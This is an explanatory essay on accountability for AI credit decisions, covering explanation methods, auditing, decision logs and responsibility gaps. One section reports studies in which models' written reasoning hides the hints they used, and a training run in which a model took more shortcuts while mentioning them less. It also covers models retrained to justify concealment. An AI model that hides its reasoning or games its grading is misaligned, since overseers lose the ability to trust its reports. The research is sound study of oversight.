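In essence, the proof for counterfactuals assumes, in line with common sense, that two nearly identical requests deserve the same answer. The model answered them differently, so it must have got one wrong. But the mistake could be the imaginary approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344, and the counterfactual cannot show which.

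Freiesleben and colleagues also construct a case in which the refusal is certainly correct. Each applicant has a number between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the lender wants to approve people from 0.5 upwards. Its faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses someone at 0.2 but would have approved them at just above 0.25. This counterfactual reveals a real fault in the model, but the refusal is still correct under the lender's policy because the person has only a 20% chance of repaying.

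The result also covers LIME and Anchors. LIME approximates the model near the applicant's case with a simple weighted sum, which shows whether each fact pushes the estimate up or down. If a higher income seems to lower her chances, the model's estimates are probably off. This follows from the theorem only if the sum fits the model closely enough, and even then every decision near hers may be correct. Anchors looks for a few facts that are enough to keep the decision unchanged in most similar cases. If those facts seem to be bad grounds for a refusal, this too may show only that the model made a mistake about someone similar.

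Better explanation software would not remove this limit. Suppose two women have identical files, each showing one missed payment, but in one file the missed payment was somebody else's. The model gives both women a score of 570, and any method that examines only the model and the file will give them the same explanation, even though only one of them has been wronged. To find the error, someone has to check the file against what actually happened.

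The credit example shows that such oddities can happen, but not how often. The researchers deliberately used a decision tree fitted too closely to its training data. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%, so a competent lender would presumably not use it. The theorems don't depend on this example, but they cover only the methods and rules of thumb the researchers analysed. Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanation methods to have the same limit, but have not proved it.

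Günther and colleagues ask whether people can learn anything from an explanation about how a model behaves in other cases. They start with all the models that might have produced an applicant's score, then keep only those that would have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this narrows down how the model could treat other people. They prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however complex, and that counterfactual explanations are uninformative if it could be any smooth function. Both become informative when the model is known to be simple enough.

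The two scoring formulas illustrate this. If the applicant knows that her score is a plain sum, she can conclude from an attribution of −40 for one missed payment that others lose 40 points for it too. She can't conclude this if the model might combine facts in any way. A lender should therefore tell her how simple its model is, along with any attributions. If the model really is a sum of three terms, the lender would do better to give her the formula, which contains all the attributions and counterfactuals.

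A complex model also makes it harder to say what the reasons for a decision *should* have been. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can make equivalent predictions that are attributed to different facts. An attribution can be faithful to the lender's model, but it doesn't show which facts make people default. A lender choosing among equally accurate models could also pick the one with the most presentable explanations.

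### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision. The most useful for the applicant is proof that her file is wrong. If she shows that the missed payment isn't hers, the lender can run the corrected file through its model and get a score of 610. It would then have to approve her or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. But if the file's only mistake were understating her income by €500, correcting it would raise her score only to 580.

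Huang and Grote call counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data, because they show what a change would do and not whether the recorded fact is true. But once the applicant knows about an error, she can use a counterfactual to check whether it changed the outcome. Both papers therefore recommend letting people try a limited number of changes to their own files. The applicant would also need to see her file to know what to change.

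The second kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers they start from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, provided that her file is accurate.

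This is a good reason to look at her case again, but it seems weaker than proof of a data error. The 30% describes the process of picking a model. If she truly falls below the cutoff, the lender was right to refuse her, no matter how many other models would have approved her. Training many models also costs money, and the lender has little reason to spend it to help people challenge its decisions.

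The third kind is evidence that the model never considered. The applicant might have a letter showing that she moved to take a permanent job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence would never increase the expected number of wrong decisions if a lender made the best possible use of its evidence. Real lenders don't, and the formula can't take a letter as an input, so someone has to judge how much weight to give it. This may favour applicants who argue well.

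None of this settles whether the lender should count a recent move. To show that moving predicts default, the lender needs data on many borrowers. Even if it predicts default, counting it may be unfair to people who had to move because their landlord sold the house. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside and hold lenders only to the lenders' own principles. Huang and Grote treat these objections as part of justifying the model as a whole, which they consider the job of developers and decision-makers, not of the individual applicant.

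The two papers seem to disagree about whether a counterfactual alone can ever justify a challenge. Huang and Grote think it sometimes can, as when a job applicant learns that she would have got an interview if she were white. Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper counts as a wrong decision. Freiesleben and colleagues count a decision as wrong if it misjudges whether someone will repay. Huang and Grote also count a decision as wrong if it depends on something the lender had no right to consider, which a counterfactual can show directly. They also require less evidence, only enough to justify a review. By that standard, even the applicant who was refused 1,344 and would have got 1,382 has a reasonable case for one.

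### Asking a language model to state its reasoning

A lender might have a language model read an applicant's file and recommend a decision, then ask it to explain the recommendation. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model uses it as input when generating the answer. An explanation that the lender requests afterwards can't have affected the recommendation.

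Sarkar (2024) calls a model's explanations of its own output "exoplanations", meaning statements that look like explanations but don't reflect the mechanism that produced the output. This warning is fair when a model is asked to explain a score from a separate formula it has never seen, but too sweeping if it means that a model's written reasoning is never connected to its answer. Researchers can test for a connection by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, and checking whether the answer changes. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), such tests found that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

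In another test, from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises the result as showing that reasoning models rarely report their use of influential hints.

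These models are now old, and results vary widely between tests. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It also cites a comparison, using only one kind of hint, in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that don't reason first. A percentage for how honest a model's reasoning is therefore means little without a description of the test.

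*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) suggests that the missing information is often present inside the model. The experiment used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes did as well as another language model that read the full reasoning. After the model finished writing, they did better. An auditor with access to the model's internals could therefore learn things that the applicant couldn't learn from its written reasons.

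Training can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model could get a high grade by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

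If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention them less often. The percentages come from a run that was not part of any production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

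Anthropic has repeatedly put similar pressure on its models' reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, and that later models trained on the earlier ones' reasoning may partly inherit its misleading style. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk reports don't rely much on written reasoning. The Google run suggests that if a lender penalised its model for citing an applicant's neighbourhood as a reason for refusal, the model could learn to stop mentioning the neighbourhood while still using it.

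Developers and deployers can also change which reasons a model gives. Nguyen and colleagues further trained three small models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating from a dataset built from Reddit posts. One version of each model learned the original rules, and another learned reversed rules that favoured self-interest. The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In half, the model was a personal assistant that had discovered a secret the user was keeping from a partner. In the other half, it was an administrator that had seen an unqualified person selected through favouritism.

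The unmodified models tended to justify their choices by safety and transparency, while those trained on the reversed rules argued for concealment to protect the user or avoid bad consequences. Some of the retrained models still used reassuring phrases such as "setting boundaries". Instructions placed before the dilemma could bring out or suppress either pattern. The retraining used only 2,894 examples and changed a small part of each model, so it may take little training to change how a model justifies itself.

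The study suggests that a loan applicant who receives a model's reasons should want to know what instructions the lender gave it. A lender could instruct its model to present every refusal as protecting the customer from debt, and the applicant couldn't tell from the letter. However, the study didn't involve loans, and it doesn't show that larger models are as easy to redirect.

### How people explain their own choices

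People are also unreliable about their reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected their choice, virtually all said no.

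In choice-blindness experiments, people defend a choice they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches. In many of the other cases, they gave reasons as readily as for their real choices, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

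The 26% is how often people noticed a trick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% is how often the model mentioned an influence on its answer, so the similar figures don't show that people and models are equally faithful. The choices between faces or between pairs of stockings were also trivial, and a loan officer who works through a written checklist probably has better access to her reasons than a shopper who likes one pair of stockings. The experiments do show that a sincere and fluent explanation can be false.

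This matters to the dispute over whether AI faces a double standard, but it doesn't excuse unfaithful explanations from people or AI. If a loan officer can't be relied on to know why she refused someone, the lender has a reason to record what she looked at and what rule she applied, and the same reason to record what its model received.

### A causal story or a justification

One response is that answerability doesn't require a faithful account of what caused the decision. Smith's definition requires a justification, which can be good even if it played no part in the decision. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not processes it can't observe. On this view, the lender should find a person who will look at the applicant's file, defend the refusal and accept the consequences if the defence fails.

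A justification worked out after the decision works well for part of what the applicant wants to know. If she asks why a recent move should count against anyone, someone has to argue that moving predicts default, that the prediction is good enough to use, and that using it is fair. That argument is no worse if nobody had thought of it when she was refused.

But a justification alone would not reveal discrimination at the nightclub. Its manager might sincerely defend a reasonable rule against trainers while the bouncer turned people away because of their race. To discover this, one has to know what actually caused the refusals. A justification alone could also leave an error in the applicant's file undetected. A lender could give an excellent defence of refusing people who miss payments without learning that she hadn't missed one.

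A fresh human review helps only if the reviewer is willing to reach a different conclusion. The participants in the choice-blindness experiment defended choices they hadn't made, so an employee's willingness to defend a refusal is weak evidence that the refusal was right. It would probably be better for the reviewer to see the file before learning the model's decision.

The lender should therefore tell the applicant accurately which facts it used, where they came from and whether changing them would have changed the result. For many models, it can work this out by keeping her file and running it again, even if nobody understands the model's inner workings. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice has already suggested that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The lender should also defend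 its rules in terms the applicant can dispute.

The lender should also have to act on the reasons it gives. Suppose it tells the applicant that it refused her because of the missed payment, and she proves that the payment was another woman's. Her score rises to 610, which is above the cutoff. If the lender now refuses her because she moved recently, either the missed payment wasn't the real reason or the lender has changed its rule since she applied, and it should have to tell her which.

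## Why AI decisions are hard to audit

If the applicant doubts the reasons the lender gives her, she needs someone else to check them. An audit is an examination of a system or decision against a stated standard by someone other than its maker or user. To audit one past refusal, an auditor needs:

1. the inputs, meaning the applicant's file exactly as the model received it that day
2. the exact version of the model and its settings, including the cutoff
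3. a record of what people did with the output, such as whether an employee reviewed the score
4. access to the system and its records
5. a standard by which to judge the decision

Nobody can recover a file or model version that wasn't kept, though a regulator can still grant access or choose a standard years after the decision.

### How the evidence goes missing

Credit files change constantly. Suppose a lender refuses a woman credit while her file wrongly lists another woman's missed payment. The credit bureau then removes the error, and the scoring firm keeps only the current file. An auditor who reruns the model might get an approval and be unable to tell whether the file or the model had changed.

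Companies update their models, which can make past decisions hard to audit. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong* (Piernot, 2026) reports that businesses often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the instructions, the thresholds or any later processing of the result. If a supplier updates its model after a lender refuses a loan but before the applicant complains, the lender may be unable to say which version it used. Some systems learn from each new case. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that any rule the owner of such a system discloses is immediately out of date.

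A scoring formula gives the same file the same score every time, but a language model may generate its words partly at random, so its output can vary even when nothing has changed. Suppose a lender uses a language model to recommend approving or refusing a loan, and an auditor later runs the same file 20 times and gets 13 refusals and 7 approvals. The auditor has not reproduced the original decision, but the results would give the applicant good reason to complain that chance played such a large part in it.

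Records of what people did can also lack detail. A log may show that an employee confirmed a refusal at 14:32 but not whether she opened the file. If it also shows that the AI's score reached her screen four seconds earlier, the auditor can at least infer that she didn't read much.

Even if all this evidence exists, the lender may refuse to share it. Kroll and colleagues accept some reasons for secrecy. A lender may want to protect a formula that competitors could copy, and its files contain other people's financial data. Borrowers who knew the formula might also change the facts it uses without becoming more likely to repay. These reasons justify withholding the formula from the public more than from an auditor who has promised confidentiality.

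If a system learned its rule from data, an auditor with access to the source code still can't find the rule in it, because the code only shows how the system learned. Kroll adds that engineers normally specify what a product should do and then check that it does. If the developer leaves the details of a lending rule to the model, the auditor has no written rule to check the model against and has to take a standard from elsewhere, such as discrimination law or the lender's own target for defaults.

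The supply chain makes all of these problems worse because it splits the evidence among several companies. The lender knows its cutoff and what its employees did, the scoring firm has the file it scored, and the developer knows how one version of the model differs from the next. Piernot says EU law is getting better at establishing which organisation has to explain a decision, but this organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. Unless a court orders disclosure, the lender may be able to get the evidence only if its contracts provide for it, so it has to plan for audits before it buys the score.

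### One refusal or a pattern of refusals

An auditor with complete records can often find out what happened in one case, but discrimination may not be visible in any single case. *AI, Explain Yourself*, in Communications of the ACM, gives credit scoring as an example of a system whose problems may show up only in its results as a whole.

Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants from one group and 36% from another. An auditor has only a sample of the lender's decisions, and samples differ by chance. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a gap where none exists and want an 80% chance, or "power", of finding a real one. The number of cases needed from each group is then roughly:

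n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64) / (0.36 − 0.30)² ≈ 960

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much the two refusal rates vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap. With 960 cases per group, the auditor would count an observed gap of about 4.2 percentage points or more as significant, and a true gap of 6 points would produce a significant result about four times in five. With only 100 cases per group, the auditor would detect a 6-point gap about 15% of the time. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 3,760 cases per group, nearly four times as many as a 6-point gap.

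A loan applicant knows only her own case, so she depends on a regulator, a researcher or the lender itself to find a pattern of discrimination across applicants. They also need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and the lender may never have recorded that.

An audit's result also depends on which standard the auditor uses. The lender approves 70% of one group and 64% of the other, a ratio of 0.91. This passes the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8, so an auditor who applied only that rule would find nothing wrong.

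Finding the pattern would not settle the applicant's case. If the two groups were equally likely to repay, applying the first group's refusal rate to the second would have avoided 6 of every 36 refusals in the second group, but the statistics don't show which six. If the groups differ in income or debt, the gap in refusal rates may have a lawful explanation.

### Decision logs

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, interviewed by Communications of the ACM, compares the records needed to assess liability for AI to the flight recorders that help investigators study plane crashes. Each time a model scored a loan applicant, the lender's software would save the applicant's file, the source of each fact in it, the model version, the settings, the score and the cutoff. It would also record what the employee saw and did, and the reasons the lender sent the applicant. If the applicant complained,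 an investigator could run the saved version on the saved file to check that it gave the same score, then remove a missed payment, for example, to see whether the result changed.

For a system that makes random choices, the log also needs the seed, a starting number that lets the software reproduce all those choices. According to Kroll and colleagues, developers can redesign software to take all its randomness from a seed, but only before the decision.

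A good log can show what a lender's AI system received and produced, but not whether a missed payment belonged to someone else or whether a credit score cutoff of 620 was fair. The lender also controls the log and might alter it after receiving a complaint. Keeping every applicant's finances on file for years creates a privacy risk, so the lender needs to limit who can read the log and how long it keeps the records.

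### Proving that a rule was applied

Kroll and colleagues propose a way to make such tampering detectable without publishing the lender's model. It uses cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a digital file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and in practice the lender cannot produce a different file that matches it. For the loan applicant, the method would work as follows:

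1. Before it accepts applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its decision rule.
2. When it decides her case, it publishes one commitment to her file and another to the outcome.
3. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the committed rule, applied to the committed file, gives the committed outcome, without seeing any of the three.
4. If she challenges the refusal, a court or regulator can make the lender reveal the rule and the file, and check that they match the commitments.

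Cryptographic commitments alone would not stop a lender from committing to meaningless data or losing the key needed to reveal it. A court could respond by assuming the worst about the missing data. A zero-knowledge proof reduces this problem because the public can check straight away that the outcome follows from the rule and the file.

Random choices need an extra safeguard, because a lender could try different seeds until one gave the result it wanted, then commit to that seed. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest taking the seed from a public draw or a trusted third party.

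The method can prove that the lender fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone, which Kroll and colleagues call "procedural regularity". It can also prove some facts about the rule, such as that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if she were a man. But it cannot prove that the rule is good. A lender could commit to refusing everyone from one neighbourhood and then prove that it had done so. A decision based on the other woman's missed payment would also pass every check, because the proof doesn't test whether the lender's file is accurate.

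*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) describes a formal check of the method. Kroll's preliminary analysis was informal and considered only how to hold the authority to account. The researchers added digital signatures, so that neither side can falsely accuse the other, and a second commitment, which the affected person makes to the data she submits. This would protect the applicant if the lender later claimed she had reported a lower income, but it would not help with the missed payment, because the credit bureau supplied that information.

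The computing power that audits require is another obstacle, and Kroll and colleagues concede that their methods can be too inefficient for some uses. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents a more efficient system for checking fairness while a model is in use. The company answers customers at close to normal speed and publishes commitments, which the auditor can check later. The system saves computing power by using probabilistic checks instead of a full proof for every customer, so it is better suited to auditing a pattern of decisions than to settling a dispute over one refusal.

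### How much an auditor can see

Audits also differ in how much of a system the auditor can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column of the table applies them to lending.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What this allows in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the resulting outputs | Running a file with and without a missed payment |
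| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | Seeing how close a model came to recommending approval |
| White-box | The whole model, including its internal numbers, with permission to retrain it | Searching systematically for files that the model handles badly |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Checking which borrowers the training data left out and what problems the developer already knew about |

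*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. Black-box testing also works on any kind of model and can cover thousands of cases. Casper and colleagues agree that black-box access is useful but think it is too weak for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that even a certified test result may not hold for new cases, so auditors need fresh test data.

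Developers worry that giving auditors more access to their models would leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on a model without copying it, having them work in secure rooms, and binding them by contract, as other industries do. They also want every audit report to state how much access the auditor had, since finding no problems means much less after a black-box test than after a full examination.

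For auditing a past decision, documents may be more useful than better access to the model's internals. An auditor who can inspect every number inside a lender's current model still can't tell whether the lender used that model to decide a loan application in March. The lender's deployment records might show which model it used.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of safety and security at the leading AI developers. The first level, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions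 behind them no longer hold. Lenders could adopt the same rule, so that none could defend a new model by citing an audit done before it was installed.

### What audits of hiring software found

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also make information about the audit public and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law. The audits compare the rates at which people of different sexes and races advance. The law sets no minimum ratio between these rates, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

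In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. But 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, which made many of the ratios hard to interpret.

Missing demographic data can change the result of a bias audit. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, which just passes the four-fifths rule. Suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 out of 120 and the ratio would be 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below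 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.

Some audits contained little information about the employer that posted them, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers and an audit might include few or none of that employer's own decisions. Where an employer had too little data, auditors could use test data, and some generated applicants' scores at random. Such an audit can't show how the tool treats real people. Many audits also omitted the tool's version number, so when results changed between 2023 and 2024, it was unclear whether the tool had changed too. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so a candidate rejected the year before would not have the relevant audit.

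The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software.

Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the department had found one. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, and that applicants often don't know that AI is screening them. The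 department invites people to report employers who break the rules, but applicants can't report the use of a tool they don't know about.

New York's experience shows that a legal duty to audit doesn't guarantee useful audits. It is weaker evidence about what auditors could achieve if they had complete data, a fixed format and a regulator that checked their work.

### When machines produce the records

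An auditor also needs independent evidence of what the right decision would have been. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that medicine could gradually lose this evidence because its AI works well. Once AI diagnoses a disease better than doctors do, hospitals that don't use it risk malpractice claims. Demand for doctors in that specialty falls, and fewer students train in it. Medical databases then fill with diagnoses made by machines, while fewer people have the skill to check them.

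If a hospital bought a sharper scanner, developers might need experts to label thousands of new images before training a model to read them. The old model could label the images only if patients had both kinds of scan. Taking a second skin photograph is merely inconvenient, but a second CT scan would expose many patients to extra radiation. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might reduce the number of images needed, which would weaken this part of the argument.

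Mistakes are harder to detect when an AI both diagnoses patients and chooses their treatment. If it always recommends the same drug for one kind of cancer, the records will contain no similar patients who had radiotherapy, so nobody can tell from them whether radiotherapy would have worked better. A mistaken diagnosis may also stay hidden for years because some tumours grow slowly. An auditor could find the records complete and consistent without learning that many patients had received the wrong treatment.

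Froomkin and colleagues worry that nobody could be confident that machine diagnoses remained good, and that improvement might stop, though they do not claim that the diagnoses must get worse. They admit that human medicine has a similar problem, since doctors can't ethically withhold treatment from dying patients to create a control group. They would change malpractice law to require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis, although this would give up some of the savings from AI. Hospitals could also have doctors diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the machine's answer, which would preserve some of the doctors' skill and provide an independent check.

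A lender that refuses everyone with a credit score below 620 never learns which of them would have repaid. An auditor can count the approved borrowers who defaulted but not the refused applicants who would have repaid. To find out, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cutoff, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

### Whether software is easier to audit than people

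In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson (2020) argues that AI should make it easier to hold people responsible. She bases accountability on keeping records rather than inspecting brains, and argues that developers can program any AI system to keep far more detailed records than a person would tolerate keeping.

Most missing evidence about AI decisions is missing because someone chose not to save or share it, not because neural networks are hard to interpret. A lender, for example, can save many scoring models and rerun them later, which it can't do with a loan officer.

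Software can leave less evidence than a person does. McCulloch's cardiologist could explain at a trial almost eight years later why she had not prescribed a drug that her notes didn't mention. Her memory may have been imperfect, but the court could question her. If a lender has deleted the model version it used to refuse an applicant and kept no log, the auditor has no comparable source of evidence. Bryson acknowledges that automation may leave fewer people who can testify about what happened.

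Better logging would not solve the problem that Froomkin and colleagues describe either. A hospital could record every step of a million machine diagnoses and still not know how many were wrong. It would need evidence that doesn't come from the machine, just as the applicant needs the credit bureau to check whose payment it was.

Bryson also stresses that detailed records are a design choice, and that companies can use the same technology to obscure who was responsible. A lender has little reason to pay for records that might help applicants prove it wrong. She proposes that the law treat a failure to build in such safeguards as negligence, so that a lender with no records would be in a worse legal position than one whose records revealed a mistake.

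## Who is responsible when no one fully controls or understands the system

An auditor with perfect records could tell the refused applicant what happened to her file, but not necessarily who should answer for it. The developer, the scoring firm, the lender and the employee who confirmed the refusal each controlled and understood only part of the process. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone is responsible in cases like this.

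### Control and knowledge

Most theories of moral responsibility include the two conditions that Coeckelbergh took from Aristotle, control and knowledge. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* applies them to medical AI. Knowledge here includes what a person should have known. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge, so neither would normally deserve blame.

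In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave people without the control and knowledge that responsibility usually requires. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, explain his argument by comparing these machines with older ones. The maker of a mechanical loom can predict what it will do in normal use, so if it injures someone, then, barring a freak breakdown, somebody is to blame for failing to foresee or prevent the injury. A learning system adapts in ways that nobody fixed in advance, so its designers and operators can't predict what it will do in a particular case, even when it works normally and performs very well overall. Matthias thought it wrong to blame them for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. The machine can't be blamed either, because it isn't conscious. He called the result a responsibility gap, in which someone seems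 to owe an answer for a harm but no one meets the usual conditions for responsibility. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* makes the more cautious claim that learning may make prediction and control very difficult.

An obvious reply is that somebody is responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* adds that ignorance doesn't always excuse people, since they can be at fault for getting into a position where they won't know what they need to. A lender that buys a score it can't explain, for example, has chosen not to understand it. But the same paper points out that a hospital that rejects opaque AI keeps its doctors' errors and biases, so it will be ignorant of something either way. The reply is therefore stronger in lending, where a transparent formula may predict defaults about as well as an opaque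 model.

Matthias's argument is also mainly about blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* separates a gap in culpability, which concerns blame and liability, from a gap in accountability, which concerns the difficulty of tracing and explaining what happened. The lender may not be to blame if it could not have foreseen that the model would give this applicant 580, but it can still open her file, find the other woman's missed payment and tell the applicant about it.

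*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* rejects Matthias's assumption that a machine can't be responsible. But even if the applicant could rightly blame the scoring model, blaming it would not correct her file.

### Many hands and the nearest human

The problem of many hands, which AIhub credits to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, can arise without machine learning and even when each person fully understands their own part, as with the Ariane 5 rocket. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed AI responsibility gap is either this older problem or the question of whether groups can be responsible as agents. That seems right in the applicant's case, because it would be just as hard to hold anyone responsible for refusing her if the scoring firm had used a formula on paper.

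In practice, people often settle the question by blaming whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents and their press coverage, and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but here the technology is protected at the expense of the nearest human operator. The *Observer* column *Moral crumple zones* lists her examples: the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane, and the safety driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

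The Uber case also shows a limit of the idea, because the nearest human is sometimes at fault. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators criticised Uber's approach to safety, but they also found that the driver had been looking at her phone. Deciding who is responsible therefore requires checking what the nearest human could have done.

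At the lender, the human closest to the decision is the employee who confirmed the refusal. Suppose the lender blames her for not opening the file but expects her to confirm 100 decisions an hour. That gives her 36 seconds for each, so the manager who set the target is more responsible than she is. AIhub adds that people in her position also quietly correct many errors before the errors cause harm, and that the AI then gets the credit for being reliable.

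### Answerability without fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks AI leaves too many people responsible, where Matthias thought it left none. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), means responsible in the sense of answerable, not blameworthy. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if:

1. they caused it or contributed to causing it, and
2. they already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

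A person can owe an answer without being at fault. Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child despite taking every reasonable precaution. He caused the death, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents, so the child's parents may demand an answer from him. The answer can be short, perhaps only that he did his best and could not prevent what happened. The parents are entitled to hear it from him even if they already know he was careful.

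Shoemaker concludes the opposite, because he thinks people answer only for what reflects their judgment. The driver neither approves of hitting pedestrians nor has any reason to drive differently in future.

Kiener's case against this view starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason not to hit anyone, and now that he has hit the child, he ought to do the next best thing. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family and add to the harm. By answering, he acknowledges that he owes them something.

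Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver should do, not as a proof. A critic could agree that the driver should speak to the parents but see this as a matter of decency rather than something the parents are entitled to demand. The difference matters to the loan applicant because she can't demand what is only a matter of decency. The lender's duty to assess her fairly gives her a stronger claim than an analogy with a road accident does.

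### From the driver to the driverless lorry

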